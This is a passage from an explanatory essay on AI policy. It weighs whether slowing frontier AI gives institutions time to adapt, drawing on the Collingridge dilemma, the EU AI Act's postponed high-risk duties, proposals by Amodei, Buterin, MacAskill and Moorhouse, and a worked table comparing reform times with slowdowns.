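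A California bill introduced in 2025 proposed private bodies of this kind and offered some protection in lawsuits to companies they certified. Amodei's proposed law also relies on licensed outsiders but offers no such protection.

### Steering technology instead of changing its speed

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in November 2023. He shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology but wants people to speed up the kinds that make defence easier than attack and don't require a powerful central authority. His examples include cleaner indoor air, which slows the spread of any airborne virus, and software that people can prove is secure.

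This is a version of differential technological development, an idea Bostrom introduced in 2002. The order in which two technologies arrive can matter more than when they arrive. Suppose AI that can design a dangerous virus is due in five years and good air filters will be common in eight. People would be exposed for three years. Delaying the AI or speeding up the filters by three years would close the gap, but earlier filters would also prevent ordinary flu.

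Steering is difficult when the same technology serves both attack and defence. An AI model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, and its developers can't train it to find only the flaws that defenders will fix. But they can decide who gets it first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. A small hospital is unlikely to be selected, though. Kapoor and Narayanan consider such efforts important but insufficient.

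Buterin doesn't think steering is always enough, so his programme includes an unusually strong emergency brake. In January 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if superintelligent AI seemed about to become dangerous.

### Who would do the work, and who would pay

Many of these proposals need research before anyone can carry them out. Kapoor and colleagues founded their Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL) partly to do that research. They plan to measure specific benefits and harms of AI, study how it disrupts work, and propose ways to make society more resilient and renew its institutions. They also plan to keep testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research. If those tests gave early warning of a jump in capabilities, they would lengthen the adaptation buffer. The lab is new,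 and its programme is still mostly a set of questions.

Nobody seems to have added up what the world spends on adapting to AI. Weyl and colleagues call it a "tiny fraction" of what companies spend on making AI more capable, but give no figure. By comparison, Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

The sums that are public range from millions to billions of dollars. In 2024 the British government set aside £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI risks, which would cover about two hours of Anthropic's computing commitments, which average about $52 billion a year. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its models through Project Glasswing, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, promised $25 billion in October 2025 for curing diseases and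 making society resilient to AI, but didn't say how it would divide the money or when it would spend it.

Governments have political reasons to spend little on resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that it requires legislatures, agencies and many local organisations to work together, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with a single order, and the company bears the cost. The benefits of resilience are also easy to overlook, because people rarely notice cyberattacks that fail.

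Charging AI companies would put more of the cost on those who create the risk. A 1% levy on Anthropic's computing would raise about $520 million a year, nearly 50 times the British fund, and would barely slow the company down. General taxation makes more sense for reforms such as faster drug trials, which would be worth paying for even without AI.

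## Can institutions adapt in time if AI is not slowed?

If AI keeps advancing at its present speed, even well-funded reforms could come too late. Regulators can't write sensible rules for a danger they don't yet understand, and by the time they understand it, millions of people may depend on the technology that causes it.

### Too early to know, too late to change

The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, as quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), and once people see the need, change has become slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, a city could easily have planned its streets to keep cars away from homes, but nobody knew what traffic would do to cities. By the time people knew, they had built suburbs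 where it was hardly possible to live without a car.

The related "pacing problem" is that technology changes faster than the law. A parliament that could pass a law in a week would solve this problem, but it still wouldn't know what to put in the law. Slowing AI would ease the pacing problem by giving the parliament more time but, as in Gans's model, would add little knowledge about harms that show up only in use.

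*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with about 40 years of experience and finds it real but less severe than Collingridge feared. Regulation often lags and then catches up. In the United States, tighter controls cut estimated deaths caused by coal-fired power stations from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. At those rates, introducing the same controls ten years earlier would have saved about 100,000 lives.

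Governments have done best with dangers that work in a familiar way, such as exhaust fumes from a new kind of engine, and with dangers concentrated in a few well-run facilities, such as nuclear power stations. They have done worst with technologies that are widespread and hard to define, or whose dangers depend on how people respond to them. AI belongs to both groups because only a few companies train frontier models, but people use them for almost everything.

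### Waiting for evidence, or legislating early

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses the Collingridge dilemma to explain why Anthropic didn't ask for strict laws sooner. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it didn't know how best to test for this or prevent it. A law written then could have required the wrong things. Amodei has seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety policy, where requirements that turn out to matter little can take up nearly all the effort while the policy leaves out major risks.

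Anthropic therefore began by supporting laws in California, New York and Illinois that make companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By June 2026, Amodei thought the evidence was clear enough for binding rules, mainly because of Claude Mythos' skill at hacking. He wanted a regulator that could block a dangerous model, much the way aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft.

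Waiting for evidence avoids bad early laws but leaves little time to pass good ones. Amodei worries that governments' first steps are already at least a year behind AI. Congress can take several years to act, and he thinks that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to outperforming human experts. In June he focused on getting governments to act faster, and three months later he was also asking companies to slow down.

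The European Union legislated early instead. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A week before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. Legislators explained that the technical standards, official guidance and national authorities weren't ready. Officials proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than six and a half years before the first of these duties will begin.

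A legislature can write a one-sentence requirement that AI be accurate, but engineers and officials then have to agree on how to measure the accuracy of, say, a hiring tool. They are still working on the standards, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have made the start of the legal duties depend on when standards were available. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan around but could arrive before the standards are ready, as the first date did.

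The postponement also widens an exemption. Companies can generally keep selling a high-risk system without meeting the duties if they put it on the market before the duties begin and don't significantly change its design afterward. They now have 16 more months to launch stand-alone systems that qualify for this exemption.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Institutions can adapt late only if the harm done in the meantime can be repaired. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts late environmental rules as a success only where nature doesn't suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage. Air pollution falls once cars become cleaner, but even the first attack with an engineered virus could be a catastrophe.

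Governments can learn from near misses instead. Airlines and aviation authorities carefully record failures that hurt nobody, and fatal accidents have declined for decades. Nuclear power stations have several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't become a catastrophe. The only large accident at a commercial reactor in the United States was at Three Mile Island in 1979, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the projected number of deaths from its radiation at zero.

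Governments could regulate frontier AI companies in a similar way, with isolated test systems, constant monitoring and compulsory reports of near misses like the Hugging Face break-in. These rules would be much less effective for open-weight models, which people can run anywhere. They would also be harder to apply to frontier AI than to a power station, because operators learn about a complex system by running a stable design for years, while AI companies replace their models within months. Slower development would therefore make this kind of learning more useful.

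### A century in ten years

Institutions would have even less time to learn if AI sped up science as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to do researchers' work would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of mental work AI can do grows hundreds of times as fast. This makes little difference while AI does only a small part of the research, but the effect can appear suddenly. Suppose people do 99 units of research a year and AI does one, and AI's contribution grows tenfold each year. Total research rises by 9% in the first year and 83% in the second, and in the third it becomes more than five times as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up most in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and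 less where researchers need slow or expensive experiments.

To show what this would mean for governments, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real discussions, later wrote that the group would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

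People wouldn't speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If a law takes two years to pass and technology advances ten times as fast, 20 years' worth of change happens between the proposal and the law, as if a law proposed for the internet of 2005 took effect in 2025.

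Slow diffusion of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor describe would help institutions adapt. Hospitals couldn't adopt a century's worth of new treatments in ten years, so medical regulators and professional bodies would have longer to adjust. Slow diffusion would help much less with weapons, hacking and crises between governments, which don't depend on wide adoption.

AI could also help institutions work faster, for example by drafting rules or summarising thousands of public comments. But negotiating and voting would still take time, so if drafting and analysis take up six of the 24 months a law needs, AI can save six months at most.

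Governments would have to change their procedures to save more time. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Congress could shorten the notice for emergencies, though outsiders would then have less time to prepare objections.

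MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help significantly but not to remove the limits set by human thought and fixed schedules. They conclude that some reforms must come before the acceleration, including agreements to share power and changes to slow institutions.

### AI inside the institutions

Using AI to speed up institutions could also make them worse at adapting. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press. They think the damage comes from using AI as its makers intend, rather than from misuse.

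They describe three kinds of damage. The first is to expertise. Staff who hand their work to AI lose practice, and newcomers have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from, so over time fewer people can recognise the system's mistakes. The second is to decision-making, because AI can hide choices people ought to argue about. When an insurer's AI rejects a medical bill, the patient may see the higher cost but not the reason for it. The third is isolation. People who work with machines rather than with one another have fewer chances to disagree, persuade and develop a shared purpose. Institutions adapt largely through such disagreements, so they would lose the ability to change when they most needed it.

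*A Response to "How AI Destroys Institutions"* (Perlman, 2026) notes that Hartzog and Silbey treat these effects as built into the technology, and so not fixable by better governance. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Research on lost skills is at an early stage, and a major study they rely on asked workers to judge their own effort. One of their footnotes describes a successful adaptation. When companies offered law schools cheap access to legal databases on condition that the schools trained students to use them, universities built free public databases instead.

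Their argument is more convincing where AI replaces human judgement. They cite a Dutch case in which an automated system falsely accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud and left them with no way to appeal. A benefit office could avoid much of this by using AI to search its files while an official makes each decision and gives the reasons. But officials cost money, so an office with a shrinking budget will be tempted to remove this check once the system seems good enough.

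Slowing frontier development would do little to address Hartzog and Silbey's concerns, because they object to AI systems that already exist. A government that shared those concerns would do better to slow the adoption of AI in courts and universities.

### When institutions no longer need people

Institutions could also stop serving people while still working efficiently. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI took over all these roles, people might still vote but would have little else to back up their demands.

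Suppose taxes on work provide 80% of a government's revenue. If a tenth of workers go on strike, the government loses 8% of its revenue while the strike lasts. If AI has replaced most workers and taxes on work provide only 10%, the same strike costs it 1%. Kulveit and colleagues compare the second case to countries where the government relies on oil revenue and has less reason to listen to its citizens.

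Solving one part of the problem can make another part worse. A universal payment funded by taxes on AI companies would protect people's incomes, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Governments could require that people, rather than AI, make important decisions, but companies would have an incentive to evade the rule, and countries without such a rule might become richer and more powerful. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect most limits on AI's influence to serve only as "stopgaps". They also suggest measuring how many major business decisions AI makes, speeding up democratic processes, and developing AI delegates that argue on people's behalf. They admit nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

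Some evidence suggests that people don't lose all their influence when a government needs them less. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy. Pensioners no longer work and rarely serve in armies, but politicians court them because they vote. However, Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and pensioners live in countries that working people still run. Both examples suggest that protections can last if people establish them early enough.

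If governments wait to learn more about AI's effects, citizens might meanwhile lose the bargaining power they need to obtain reforms, a drawback that Collingridge's dilemma doesn't fully capture. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long slowdown would interrupt that progress, but during a short one, companies could keep replacing workers with the models they already had.

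### How quickly have institutions changed in a crisis?

Optimists about adaptation can point out that institutions often move much faster after a disaster. In October 1937 doctors in the United States reported that patients were dying after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that contained a poisonous solvent. It killed more than 100 people. On 25 June 1938, about eight and a half months after the first reports, President Roosevelt signed a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe.

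The European Union took a similar time to ban AI "nudification" systems, which make realistic nude images of people without their consent. Around New Year 2026, people used the chatbot Grok to create large numbers of sexualised images of women and children. In response to the scandal, legislators added the ban to the law that postponed the high-risk duties, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including design requirements entered into force* (2026) records that the law came into force on 27 July. The ban took effect on 2 December. The law therefore came into force about seven months after the scandal, and the ban took effect about 11 months after it.

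In both cases a bill was already under way. Congress had been considering a new drug law since 1933, and the European Commission had proposed its changes to the AI Act in November 2025. Both dangers were also narrow and easy to describe. A crisis can evidently get a prepared reform passed, but these cases don't show that a government could design rules for self-improving AI from scratch in eight months.

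Larger changes take longer. Based on MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, creating the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union took up to about six and a half years. That was remarkably quick, but it followed a war that killed tens of millions of people.

Even the two fast reforms were slow compared with AI progress. A government that started work the day a dangerous capability first appeared, and took as long as Congress did in 1938, would finish about six weeks after a seven-month adaptation buffer ran out. It would finish much later if it waited for a disaster before starting.

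### When does extra time help?

Whether slowing AI helps institutions adapt depends on how long the reform takes and whether anyone has started it. Suppose again that the adaptation buffer is seven months, and that a slowdown binding all developers would add six more. The table shows how prepared society would be if work on the reform began when the capability first appeared.

| Time needed for the reform | Without a slowdown | With a six-month slowdown |
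|---|---|---|
| 5 months | Ready 2 months early | Ready 8 months early |
| 11 months | Unprotected for 4 months | Ready 2 months early |
| 36 months | Unprotected for 29 months | Unprotected for 23 months |
| Nobody starts it | Unprotected from month 7 onwards | Unprotected from month 13 onwards |

Slowing and adapting are complements in the second row, where neither would be enough alone. In the first row, the reform works without a slowdown. In the last, the slowdown postpones the harm by six months, but the government mostly wastes that time because society ends up no better prepared.

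In the third row, the slowdown shortens the unprotected period but still leaves almost two years of it. To avoid this, the government would have to start much earlier or arrange a much longer slowdown. If the harm is irreversible, 23 months without protection might be no better than 29.

The table also shows that cutting an 11-month reform to five months protects society at least as well as a six-month slowdown, without delaying any of AI's benefits. Governments could speed up some reforms this way by drafting laws and training inspectors in advance, but not all, because it takes years to train a doctor or build public trust in a new court.

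A slowdown also has to be long enough to matter. Anthropic's six-week delay, which will postpone dangerous capabilities by an estimated two to three days, wouldn't noticeably change any row. The European postponement gives standards bodies 16 more months to finish their work, but it delays the rules rather than the technology. Companies can use that time to develop and release new systems that may need different standards.

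Institutions can adapt partly by slowing some of AI's effects. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recommends wage insurance, tax incentives for keeping staff and similar policies, partly to slow job losses. He accepts that they would make markets less efficient, but sees them as "buying us time" to work out how people can find purpose if AI does most of the work. None of these policies requires slowing frontier AI development.

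### Competing for the same politicians

Slowing AI and adapting to it can complement each other but still compete for political attention. Legislatures can pass only a few major AI laws, and governments have few officials who understand the technology. Amodei thinks AI's visible dangers and the public backlash have opened a "window of opportunity" in which politicians are unusually willing to act. If campaigners used this opportunity to demand a ban that failed, hospitals might get no help with their security. If governments used it only for measures that AI companies like, such as grants to hospitals, they might never get the power to block a dangerous model.

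Urgent repairs also take up legislators' time. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that legislators treated the high-risk duties with "utmost priority" because the August deadline was close. They spent much of this effort changing dates in a two-year-old law.

Governments can reduce the competition between slowing AI and adapting to it by starting with measures that serve both. Compulsory incident reports and independent tests, for example, would help a regulator decide whether to slow a company down and would show defenders what to fix.

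They can also put several measures in one law, as the European Union did with the postponement and the nudification ban. The European Parliament passed that law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Combining measures is riskier when one is unpopular, because a resilience fund that most legislators support could fail along with a speed limit that they don't.
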